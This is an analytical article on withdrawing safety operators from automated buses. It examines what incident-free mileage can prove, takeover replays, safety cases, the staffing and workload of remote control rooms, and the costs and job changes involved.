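Tampere's buses have no driver aboard, but a remote centre monitors them in real time and can intervene. Tamminen writes that the centre has a continuous sound and video link to each bus, and that passengers can reach it through an emergency call system. Tamminen also writes that experience and test results showed the service could run safely without a driver. An outsider would need to know how often the operators took over, and what would have happened if they hadn't, to judge that claim.

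The buses also have no wheelchair ramp or wheelchair space, according to Kaleva. Removing staff from a bus is easier when the passengers most likely to need them can't board. Another city could copy Tampere's low speed and seat belts, but line 301 is not evidence that an accessible bus can manage without staff.

### Who is aboard elsewhere

A headline that calls a service "driverless" is not reliable evidence that it runs without staff aboard. WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) describes a free shuttle, run by the company Beep, with four stops along about a mile of road. An attendant is always aboard and can take manual control, which makes the attendant a safety operator. Atlanta has therefore not begun to withdraw its operators.

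| Service | Position in 2026 | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Stavanger | Approved in April; start of passenger service unconfirmed | A host who does not drive, under the approved plan |
| Tampere, line 301 | No safety operator since 24 June | No driver; remote monitoring |
| Atlanta | Year-long pilot, under way by June | An attendant who can take manual control |
| Jacksonville, Florida | In service since 30 June 2025 | Unclear from the published totals |
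| Oslo | On-demand cars and vans, not buses | A safety operator in the driver's seat |
| Zürich Airport | Two shuttles on the airport's grounds, reported in September | No human monitor |

Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, plans to remove its safety operators eventually, as the technology matures. The Zürich shuttles run on the grounds of a single airport (Borrás, 2026, *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*), so they provide little evidence about buses in city traffic.

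Japan's economy ministry plans to test driverless public buses from fiscal 2027, which begins in April 2027. Bus operators, vehicle makers and developers of remote monitoring systems could apply until 29 July 2026, according to The Straits Times. Involving all three makes sense because taking the driver off a bus changes the vehicle, the control room and how the company looks after passengers.

### What a clean record can prove

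Jacksonville's automated service, NAVI, has published some of the clearest figures. In its first year it covered more than 61,000 miles in automated mode and carried over 15,200 passengers without a safety incident caused by the driving system, according to Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026). A simple calculation shows that this record does little to rule out a high incident rate.

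Suppose incidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without an incident is then e^(−*rn*). The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For 61,000 miles, the limit is 3 ÷ 61,000, or about 49 incidents per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that with 95% confidence.

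A comparison with ordinary buses must use rates for the same kind of event. American transit agencies report a collision to the federal National Transit Database if someone dies or needs to be taken for medical care, a vehicle has to be towed, or the damage reaches $25,000. Ordinary buses have very roughly three such collisions per million miles. Jacksonville's upper limit is about 16 times as high.

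If NAVI also averaged three incidents per million miles, it would have had an 83% chance of completing its first year without one. At five times that rate, the chance would still have been 40%. A year without an incident is therefore weak evidence that the system is as safe as an ordinary bus.

Even this comparison is too generous, because the federal register includes collisions regardless of who caused them, while the Jacksonville figure covers only incidents caused by the driving system. If bus drivers cause a third of the collisions in the register, the comparable rate for ordinary buses is one per million miles, and NAVI would need three million miles without an incident to match it. It would be simpler to count every NAVI collision that meets the federal definition and determine fault later.

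Whether the Gothenburg collision counts as an incident depends on the definition. Karsan (2026) told investors that a tram approaching from behind had struck the bus. A count of incidents "caused by the system" might leave the collision out, even though the system had just braked sharply. The federal definition would include it because the bus had to wait for a tow, as The Machine Record notes.

The table applies the rule of three to larger totals.

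| Distance without an event | Highest rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 61,000 miles (Jacksonville's first year) | 49 per million miles |
| 99,000 miles (Karsan's e-ATAK projects, if none had an event) | 30 per million miles |
| 1 million miles | 3 per million miles |
| 275 million miles | 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the US road death rate |

At Jacksonville's pace, one million miles would take 16 years. Companies can reach that distance sooner by combining their records, and Sustainable Bus puts the total for Karsan's e-ATAK projects at 160,000 kilometres (99,000 miles). But combining records assumes that driving in one city is evidence of how the buses will perform in another, and that the software stayed much the same. After a major update, the company has to explain why the older miles still count.

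A single event would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*. For 99,000 miles, the limit would rise from 30 to 48 per million miles.

Tampere could not have relied on mileage either. Even if two buses had driven line 301 without a break for 16 hours a day, from the start of November until the operators left, they would have covered only about 42,000 miles. The case for removing the operators has to rest mainly on the low speed, the seat belts and the simple route.

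Mileage is even weaker evidence of what happens inside the bus. NAVI carried about one passenger for every four miles it drove, or about 42 passengers a day. Even if none of its passengers was assaulted or fell ill, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one in 5,000 passengers, and a busy city route could carry 5,000 people in a day or two.

### What would have happened without the operator

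The calculation has a more serious weakness if someone aboard could take over. A clean record then reflects the driving system and that person together, so it doesn't show how safely the system would drive once the company removes the person.

Suppose a safety operator took over for safety reasons once every 100 miles, or 610 times in 61,000 miles. If 1% of those takeovers prevented a crash, the bus would have had about six crashes without the operator, or 100 per million miles. That is twice the upper limit calculated from the clean record. The takeover figures are invented, but they show why 3/*n* can't predict how the bus would do without an operator.

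Counting takeovers isn't enough to decide when the operator can leave. An operator who brakes early may have prevented a death or interrupted a safe manoeuvre, and the log records a takeover in both cases. At Didcot, operators often took over only for comfort or punctuality. A company can also reduce the count by telling its operators to intervene less, which makes the bus more dangerous.

Engineers can learn more by replaying each takeover in a simulator:

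1. They take the recording of the seconds before the takeover and rebuild the street, with the position and speed of everyone nearby.
2. They remove the operator's braking or steering and let the bus's own software continue.
3. They repeat the run many times with small changes. A cyclist might brake half a second later, for example, or the road might be wetter.
4. They record how often the bus hits something, how fast it is going, and how hard it brakes when it avoids a collision.

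If 600 of the 610 replays end harmlessly whatever the engineers change, the company can concentrate on the other ten. It should fix the software, replay all 610 with the new version, and then test the ten on a closed course. Replaying only the ten would miss any new mistakes the fix introduced.

Replays can mislead, however. If engineers build the simulation from the bus's own list of the objects around it, a pedestrian the system missed won't appear. They therefore need the raw camera and lidar recordings, and somebody has to check these for anyone the system overlooked. Once the simulated bus leaves the path the real one took, the recordings also stop matching the scene, and the software is responding to artificial sensor data.

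Other road users are harder still to simulate. A real driver might not have swerved to avoid the bus, so if the simulated driver always does, the bus will look safer than it is. Engineers can test their assumptions on close calls in which the operator did not intervene. If the simulator can't reproduce what happened in those, they have little reason to trust its results for the takeovers.

Engineers also have nothing to replay on sections of the route where operators always drive by hand. Before the company removes the operator, it has to either let the bus drive those sections itself, with an alert operator ready to take over, or leave them out of the service.

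### What a safety case adds

Even perfect replays would cover only situations that the bus has already met. A safety case also has to deal with those it hasn't. It starts from a claim, such as "this bus is safe enough on this route without a safety operator", and breaks it into smaller claims until the company can support each one with evidence. For a tunnel like Stavanger's, part of it might look like this:

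| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The bus rarely stops in the tunnel | Records of every trip through it, including those in heavy traffic |
| Drivers behind get enough warning if it does | Tests of the hazard lights and the tunnel's own signs |
| The control room can see and speak to passengers | Connection tests along the whole tunnel, at busy times |
| Everyone can get out if there is smoke | A timed drill with the fire service, including a wheelchair user |
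| Somebody can move the bus afterwards | A named recovery team with a tested response time |

The company would learn a good deal about the fourth claim from one fire drill, but almost nothing from driving through the tunnel ten thousand times without a fire.

This approach also shows which evidence no longer applies when another employee leaves the bus. If the host led passengers out during the drill, the evidence supports only a service with a host aboard, and the company would have to repeat the drill without staff before removing the host. The company could not learn this from total mileage, which is the same with or without a host.

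Other parts of the industry use safety cases as a condition for launch. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the truck developer Kodiak described progress towards "closing" its safety case when it announced plans for long-haul trips without a driver. A safety case is closed when every claim in it has supporting evidence. The company should keep checking those claims afterwards, because a new building site on the route can undermine a claim that was true last month.

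The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case and found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A bus company could easily make the same mistake after running automated buses successfully for four years.

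An independent reviewer is some protection, if the reviewer can see the raw data and has the authority to say no. While the safety operator is still aboard, the company should also write down the conditions that would bring the operator back after removal. Managers will be under pressure to explain away an incident, and a written rule is harder to argue with. For example, the rule could be that the operator returns from the next departure after any collision, whoever seems to be at fault, and stays until engineers have replayed the collision and the reviewer agrees that the operator can leave again.

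Launch dates add to the pressure. In March 2026, Karsan announced its target for Stavanger, a month before the roads authority gave its approval. Companies have to plan, and there is no sign the target influenced the authority. But the person who decides whether the operator can leave should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

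## Supervising buses from a control room

When a safety operator leaves the bus, a remote supervisor and a crew that can travel to the bus each take on part of the job. Few bus services have reached this stage, so most public detail about the work comes from companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and trucks. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Their replies, together with research in control rooms and simulators, give bus companies a fair idea of what to expect.

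### From the first alert to the field crew

In some control rooms, each supervisor watches several vehicles on screen, while in others supervisors respond only when a vehicle requests help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses the second approach. An agent typically spends a few seconds on a request and is then free to help any other vehicle. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles, which is too many for one person to watch on video (Waymo, 2026). But responding to requests works only if the vehicle detects that it needs help, and Koopman's main worry was that a vehicle might fail to detect this.

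Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's remote staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer them. A letter from the taxi developer Motional, published in the same collection, describes how a request usually goes:

1. The vehicle meets something ambiguous, such as unusual traffic controls, and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends the control room a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
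3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The automated driving system checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe at that moment.
5. If this doesn't solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

Bus supervisors also have to look after passengers. Motional's agents cannot see or hear the inside of the car, but a bus supervisor would need to, because a standing passenger may have fallen. *The Impacts of Vehicle Automation on the Public Transportation Workforce* (2022), a National Academies study for American transit agencies, predicts that remote operators will answer passengers, probably by video call, and watch the interior for trouble. A supervisor talking to someone with chest pains can't also judge whether another bus may pass a van, so the bus company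 needs a second supervisor, or at least a rule about which bus has to wait.

The field crew does the jobs that need someone at the bus, such as freeing a jammed ramp or walking passengers to another bus. It may also have to drive the bus away, so at least one member must be qualified to drive it. A company should measure how long the crew takes in heavy traffic to get to the point on the route that is hardest to reach, because whatever has blocked the bus may also delay the crew.

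### What a slow or lost connection does

Almost all the companies told the senator that their staff give only remote assistance, meaning advice or permission. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is nearly stopped and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

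The distinction matters most when the connection is poor. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' answers by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A bus at 25 km/h moves about two metres in that time, so a remote driver would see the view from two metres behind the bus's current position, and the driver's commands would take more time to reach the bus.

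| Connection | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of 0.3 seconds | Little effect, if the system checks the road before acting | At 25 km/h, the bus is two metres ahead of the picture |
| Delay of several seconds | The advice may be out of date, and the bus waits longer | The bus has to stop |
| Connection lost | The system still controls the bus, but nobody can answer its request | Nobody is driving, so the bus must stop itself at once |

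Motional's cars go to a safe position and stop if they lose the connection while someone is helping them remotely. This is sensible on an ordinary street but could be wrong in a tunnel, where the signal is weakest and a stopped bus is most dangerous. If the road ahead is clear and the bus can drive without advice, it would be better for it to leave the tunnel before stopping. The company has to decide what the bus should do before the service opens, because nobody can send it instructions once the connection is lost.

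The supervisor usually adds much more delay than the network does. Mutzenich (2022) argues that a remote operator inevitably has less situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening around the vehicle) than someone inside it. Building that awareness from a few camera pictures takes time.

Supervisors can also be wrong. Every company assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to an incident that the NTSB investigated. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. A driving system can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is much less able to check a remote worker's reading of a sign or signal that it couldn't interpret itself.

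### What the Carnegie Mellon researchers saw

*Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations* (Fox and Martelaro, 2025) gives the best account of a control room for automated shuttles. Between July 2024 and June 2025, their team at Carnegie Mellon University studied a company that runs automated shuttles in several American cities. The team rode the shuttles, sat in the company's remote operations centre, and interviewed attendants, operators and support staff. They then analysed the physical and mental demands of each task, assessed the seats and screens, and mapped how staff passed information to one another.

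The attendants aboard were physically uncomfortable. Their seats had too little cushioning and lower-back support, and they had to keep turning round to see what was happening. The display was at an awkward height, so they repeatedly raised their arms to use it, which strained them and made them less accurate. At one site with complex traffic, they often had to drive manually and described the work as mentally and physically tiring. Operators on the American shuttle for older and disabled people had made similar complaints about the seat and screen several years earlier, so the industry has been slow to solve some problems that are fairly cheap to fix.

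The control room also made it hard to pay attention. Staff looked after several shuttles at once and often needed more than ten computer windows open. Critical alerts appeared only as a visual cue in one tab of one application, so someone reading a map in another window could easily miss them.

The shuttle's emergency call button connected passengers to a support centre overseas, not to the team watching the shuttle. The person who answered might not know the street or be able to see the vehicle, and would have to contact the local team before anything happened. Staff also could not always get a shuttle's diagnostic data remotely, so people sent photographs through a messaging service to help find faults.

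The researchers also went to Canada to watch a transit agency test a system that warns bus drivers of a likely collision. The buses were not automated, but the tests show how people respond to alerts. Drivers approached pedestrian dummies at a test facility while the team recorded video and tracked the drivers' eye movements. The drivers often missed the visual alert because of where the panel was, and relied on a sound that came later. The system's warnings were also unreliable for shorter pedestrians, for people using mobility aids, and during left turns.

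The Canadian tests were easier than real driving because the speed limit was 20 km/h and each test had only one pedestrian. Some drivers instinctively braked early, although they were told to wait so that the researchers could measure their reactions. Braking early is a good habit in traffic, but it spoils the measurement, and a company testing remote supervisors may well have the same problem.

Fox and Martelaro recommend audible alerts for urgent problems, larger or additional monitors, and a clear division of who watches which shuttle. These are reasonable, inexpensive changes. The researchers studied only one unnamed shuttle company, and they don't report how many people they interviewed or how often staff missed an alert. Their fieldwork is good evidence that these weaknesses exist in a working control room, but it doesn't show how common they are or how much harm they do.

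Moving the supervisor off the bus doesn't solve the attention problem. Ten open windows on a computer distract a remote supervisor, much as passengers' questions distract a safety operator. The remote supervisor also misses some cues that helped the safety operator, such as feeling the bus brake or hearing a passenger shout. Sound alerts help because staff don't have to be looking at the right tab to notice them. But the alerts only cover problems the software has detected, so any others will go unnoticed unless a person spots them.

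Breaks matter in a control room too, and companies schedule them very differently. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility, which serves transit agencies, gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. May Mobility's approach looks safer, but neither company has published evidence of how well its staff pay attention towards the end of a shift.

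### How many vehicles one person can watch

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) attribute much of this variation to studies that combined watching vehicles with helping them. A person who spends five minutes on each problem can watch fewer vehicles than someone who passes problems on, so their experiment at Coventry University tested only watching.

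*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a study of 24 experienced drivers who had little experience of monitoring. They each completed four 15-minute trials, one with three simulated cars and the others with five, seven and nine, driving around a model of suburban Coventry. A 50-inch screen showed the view ahead of each car, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion". The border around each picture was green for a moving car, amber after ten seconds at a standstill, and red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to move again.

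Most stops were harmless and lasted about 20 seconds. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop designed to tempt the participant to act. For example, it might stay put after the light turned green, or stop with no reason given. Participants had to decide whether to hand the car to an imaginary colleague. The researchers measured the accuracy of these decisions and the participants' workload and situation awareness.

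Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, participants tended to micromanage and handed over cars that didn't need help. According to the study's abstract, people could handle a temporary surge to nine cars without performing significantly worse, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that their performance "dropped considerably". Five is therefore the safer figure for planning.

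Participants took an average of 13 seconds to respond. That delay is acceptable for a stationary car, but a bus travelling at 25 km/h would cover 90 metres in that time. The experiment tested only whether people noticed stopped vehicles, not whether they could spot a moving vehicle about to hit someone, so the result doesn't mean that one remote supervisor can replace five safety operators.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of their unnecessary interventions came while a car was dropping off or picking up passengers. This is a particular problem for buses, since five buses that each stop for passengers every two minutes would make 150 stops an hour. Participants suggested a camera inside the vehicle or messages about passengers' progress. A message that a wheelchair user is boarding, for example, would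 explain most long waits at a stop.

The screen strongly influenced people's decisions. When a car signaled for help, they intervened 92% of the time, and when it didn't, they left it alone 94% of the time. The researchers left out the amber border during the final event for one car in each trial, expecting people to miss more problems. Instead, people intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. The border apparently reassured them that the car had detected that it had stopped. That prevents needless interventions, but it may also lead a supervisor to ignore a bus that hasn't detected that it is stuck.

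The trials also lasted only fifteen minutes, which is too short to show whether attention fades. With five cars, participants faced one of the longer, tempting stops about every two minutes, whereas a supervisor of a mature bus service might have very little to do for hours. Participants didn't talk to passengers or solve the problems they found. Five buses is probably too many for a supervisor who has to do both.

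### How many supervisors ten buses need

When a control room only responds to requests, the limit is different: how long buses and passengers can wait for an answer. In an illustrative example with invented figures, ten buses each send an average of one request an hour, and a supervisor spends an average of three minutes on each. The supervisor therefore averages 30 minutes of work an hour, a load of 0.5.

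This work would keep one supervisor busy for half of every hour, so if requests come at random, about half of them will arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another. With two supervisors, the share of requests that has to wait is *a*²/(2 + *a*), where *a* is the load, according to a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges. The formula also assumes that the length of requests varies randomly. For a load of 0.5, the share is 0.25 ÷ 2.5, or a tenth.

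| Buses | Supervisors | Requests that wait | Average wait for those that do | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 6 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 2 minutes | Under 1% |
| 20 | 2 | 33% | 3 minutes | 6% |

A six-minute wait in the middle of a junction is unacceptable, so ten buses need two supervisors even though the work would fill only a quarter of their time. The last row shows the advantage of a larger control room. Two people supervising 20 buses have as many buses each as one person supervising ten, but a request is less likely to wait because either can answer it.

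Breaks reduce this protection. If both supervisors follow May Mobility's pattern of ten minutes off for every 75 worked, and never take breaks at the same time, one of them will be alone nearly a quarter of the time, even without counting lunch. About a fifth of requests will then have to wait, roughly twice as many as in the table. The company needs someone who can cover breaks, such as a dispatcher with the same training.

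The result also depends heavily on how often buses need help. If each bus needs help twice an hour, the load doubles to 1. A single supervisor would then keep falling further behind, and even with two, a third of requests would wait. Every company Markey questioned refused to disclose how often its vehicles need assistance. A transit authority should insist on getting this figure and the length of the longest calls before it signs a contract, since one sick passenger could occupy a supervisor for half an hour.

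Emergency calls should interrupt other work in the control room, because a bus that needs permission to overtake a parked van can safely wait a little longer. Staff who are helping one bus should also be free to concentrate on it. People in a study reported by Newcastle University (2024) wanted remote drivers who did not multitask and who worked in the same country as the vehicle. Their preference for drivers in the same country is also a good reason not to send passengers' emergency calls overseas.

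### When one event stops many buses

Erlang's formula assumes that buses get into trouble independently, but a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update can stop all of them at once. Average load doesn't predict how long buses will wait for help when that happens. If ten buses need help at the same moment and each request takes exactly three minutes, a single supervisor won't reach the last bus for 27 minutes. With two supervisors, the last pair waits 12 minutes.

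On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

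Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he blamed Waymo's management of the operation, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble, though their software did not appear to have failed. His criticism seems right, because Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller and evidently had not checked whether its staff could still answer them all in a large power cut.

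The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An outage like this leaves vehicles needing help and makes it harder for the control room to reach them. A second mobile provider offers little protection if both providers' masts lose power.

The order in which staff help vehicles also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Handling requests in the order they arrived could waste time on a car that was still blocked in. A bus supervisor should first help anyone in danger, then deal with any bus blocking an ambulance or other buses, and leave buses waiting safely at stops until last.

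A bus company can prepare for this more easily than a taxi company, because it knows its routes and how many buses run on them. It can decide in advance how many unanswered requests it will accept before suspending the service, and where each bus should stop. It also needs enough field workers to reach several buses at once, since one worker can't help 300 people on ten stranded buses with 30 passengers each. The company should rehearse its response with the connection switched off.

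### Whether removing the driver saves money

Wolmar doubts that automated buses will ever save money. The table gives a test case of ten buses, using his estimate of £75,000 a year for a driver. The other figures are invented for illustration, on the assumption that staffing a supervisor's desk costs as much as staffing a driver's seat, that a host costs less than a driver, and that sensors, software and the data connection cost £30,000 per bus per year.

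| Yearly cost for ten buses | Ordinary drivers | No staff aboard | A host on every bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, £75,000 per bus | £750,000 | – | – |
| Hosts, £55,000 per bus | – | – | £550,000 |
| Two supervisors always on duty | – | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| One field worker and a van | – | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Equipment, £30,000 per bus | – | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Total** | **£750,000** | **£540,000** | **£1,090,000** |

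Compared with employing drivers, running the buses with no staff aboard saves the company £210,000 a year, while putting hosts aboard costs it an extra £340,000. Whether the company keeps hosts therefore affects its budget more than any likely change in sensor prices.

Savings also depend on fleet size. Without staff aboard, each bus saves £45,000 after paying for its equipment, so it takes six buses to cover the £240,000 for supervisors and the field worker. A trial with one bus cannot save money. In Cambridge, for example, the Greater Cambridge Partnership has applied for funding to upgrade one bus to Level 4, according to BusAndTrainUser's *Autonomous bus trials in Cambridge* (2026). On the figures above, equipment and a single supervisor for that bus would cost £105,000 a year, more than its driver. Such a trial may still be worth paying for as research.

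Adding buses does not help if each one has a host, because the host and the equipment together cost £85,000, which is more than the driver costs. If the equipment cost fell to £15,000 per bus, each bus would save £5,000, and the company would need 48 buses to pay for the same control room and field worker. But two supervisors could not keep up with 48 buses that each needed help once an hour.

A company could save the host's wages by leaving passengers on their own, but it might lose some fares. Wolmar expects people who don't know the route to avoid a bus with nobody to ask, and sees no good way to stop passengers travelling without paying. CPT (2025), the trade association for British bus and coach companies, notes that passenger surveys have long found the driver very important to the journey. Stonham (2025) reports in *Autonomous bus service passenger shortcomings identified in TRL study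 for DfT* that researchers working for the British government have also raised concerns about customer service on buses without staff. The table leaves out lost fares, so its saving of £210,000 is probably too high.

Supporters reply that cost per bus is the wrong comparison where companies can't find drivers. Olav Madland, whose company Applied Autonomy supplies the Stavanger control room's software, says one remote operator can support several vehicles, so services could continue or even expand where recruitment has failed (Awan, 2026, *Norway launches autonomous bus operations without safety driver*). Madland is selling the system, but this limited argument is sound. In the example, two supervisors and a field worker replace ten drivers. With hosts, the company needs 13 people on duty instead of ten, though few of them have to be bus drivers.

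Human Transit's *A Next Step for Autonomous Buses?* (2023) makes the more ambitious argument that in wealthy countries, where the driver accounts for most of the cost of running a bus, a city could run many more driverless buses on the same budget. Vancouver's trains already come every few minutes late at night because they need no drivers. In the example, the £750,000 that pays for ten drivers would cover the equipment and remote staff for 17 buses. The city would still have to buy and power the extra seven, and about a quarter of requests would have to wait for a supervisor. Even so, passengers would get a bus every six minutes instead of every ten, which could be worth more to them than a lower subsidy.

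This benefit also disappears if every bus needs a host. Leunig, in *Self-driving buses*, predicts that the buses will be faster and safer and need less subsidy. Faster buses would help even with staff aboard, because a bus that finishes its route sooner can make more trips for the same wages. So far, though, automated buses such as the one at Didcot have tended to be slower.

Wolmar is therefore right about small trials and services that keep someone on every bus. A larger fleet with no staff aboard could save money, but only if buses seldom need help and passengers can manage without a host, and the industry has not yet demonstrated either. A company could also keep hosts only on late or busy trips. If hosts worked a quarter of the hours in the example, they would cost about £137,500, and the company would still save around £72,500.

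### How the jobs change

The National Academies study describes what each job in a transit agency would involve with an employee on the bus and with remote operation.

| Job | Employee still aboard | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|
| Bus operator | Mostly helps passengers; watches the bus and can press a stop button; does more vehicle checks | Helps several buses past obstacles; answers passengers and emergencies from a distance; no longer checks vehicles |
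| Dispatcher | Still deals mainly with operators on the buses | Oversees whole routes and the remote operators |
| Street supervisor | Investigates incidents and organises diversions | Often reaches an incident first; helps passengers and fixes minor faults |
| Mechanic | Maintains sensors, cameras and computers as well as the bus | The same |
| Service person | Cleans and fuels buses; also cleans and inspects the sensors | Also checks the bus before and after each trip |

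The street supervisor's job will probably become more critical under remote operation, according to the study. An operator aboard the bus is already at the scene of every breakdown, and the street supervisor comes to help. Without that operator, the street supervisor may be the first employee passengers see. If an agency replaces ten drivers with two people in a control room, its budget will be too low unless it includes the street supervisor's added work.

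Once the safety operator leaves, service staff at the depot also become responsible for noticing problems such as a scratched lens before the bus goes out. Mechanics need new skills in electronics and diagnostics, although manufacturers will probably do much of the specialised repair work at first, under warranty. Fox and Martelaro want maintenance staff as well as operators to learn what the technology cannot do.

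Bus drivers have useful experience for the remote job, but they may not want it. Someone who chose the work because they like driving and meeting passengers would spend the day at a screen, and on a quiet line might wait a long time between requests. A company should let drivers try a few shifts in the control room before counting on them to move there. These trials would also put the retraining that unions request on a more realistic basis.

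The National Academies' *The Impacts of Vehicle Automation on the Public Transportation Workforce* is less useful for predicting how many jobs will disappear, because the researchers calculated the effects on staffing as if automation arrived all at once. They also had to assume that passengers would accept it and transit agencies would embrace it. In practice, a company will convert one route at a time, and for several years it will need both drivers for its ordinary buses and a control room for the automated ones.
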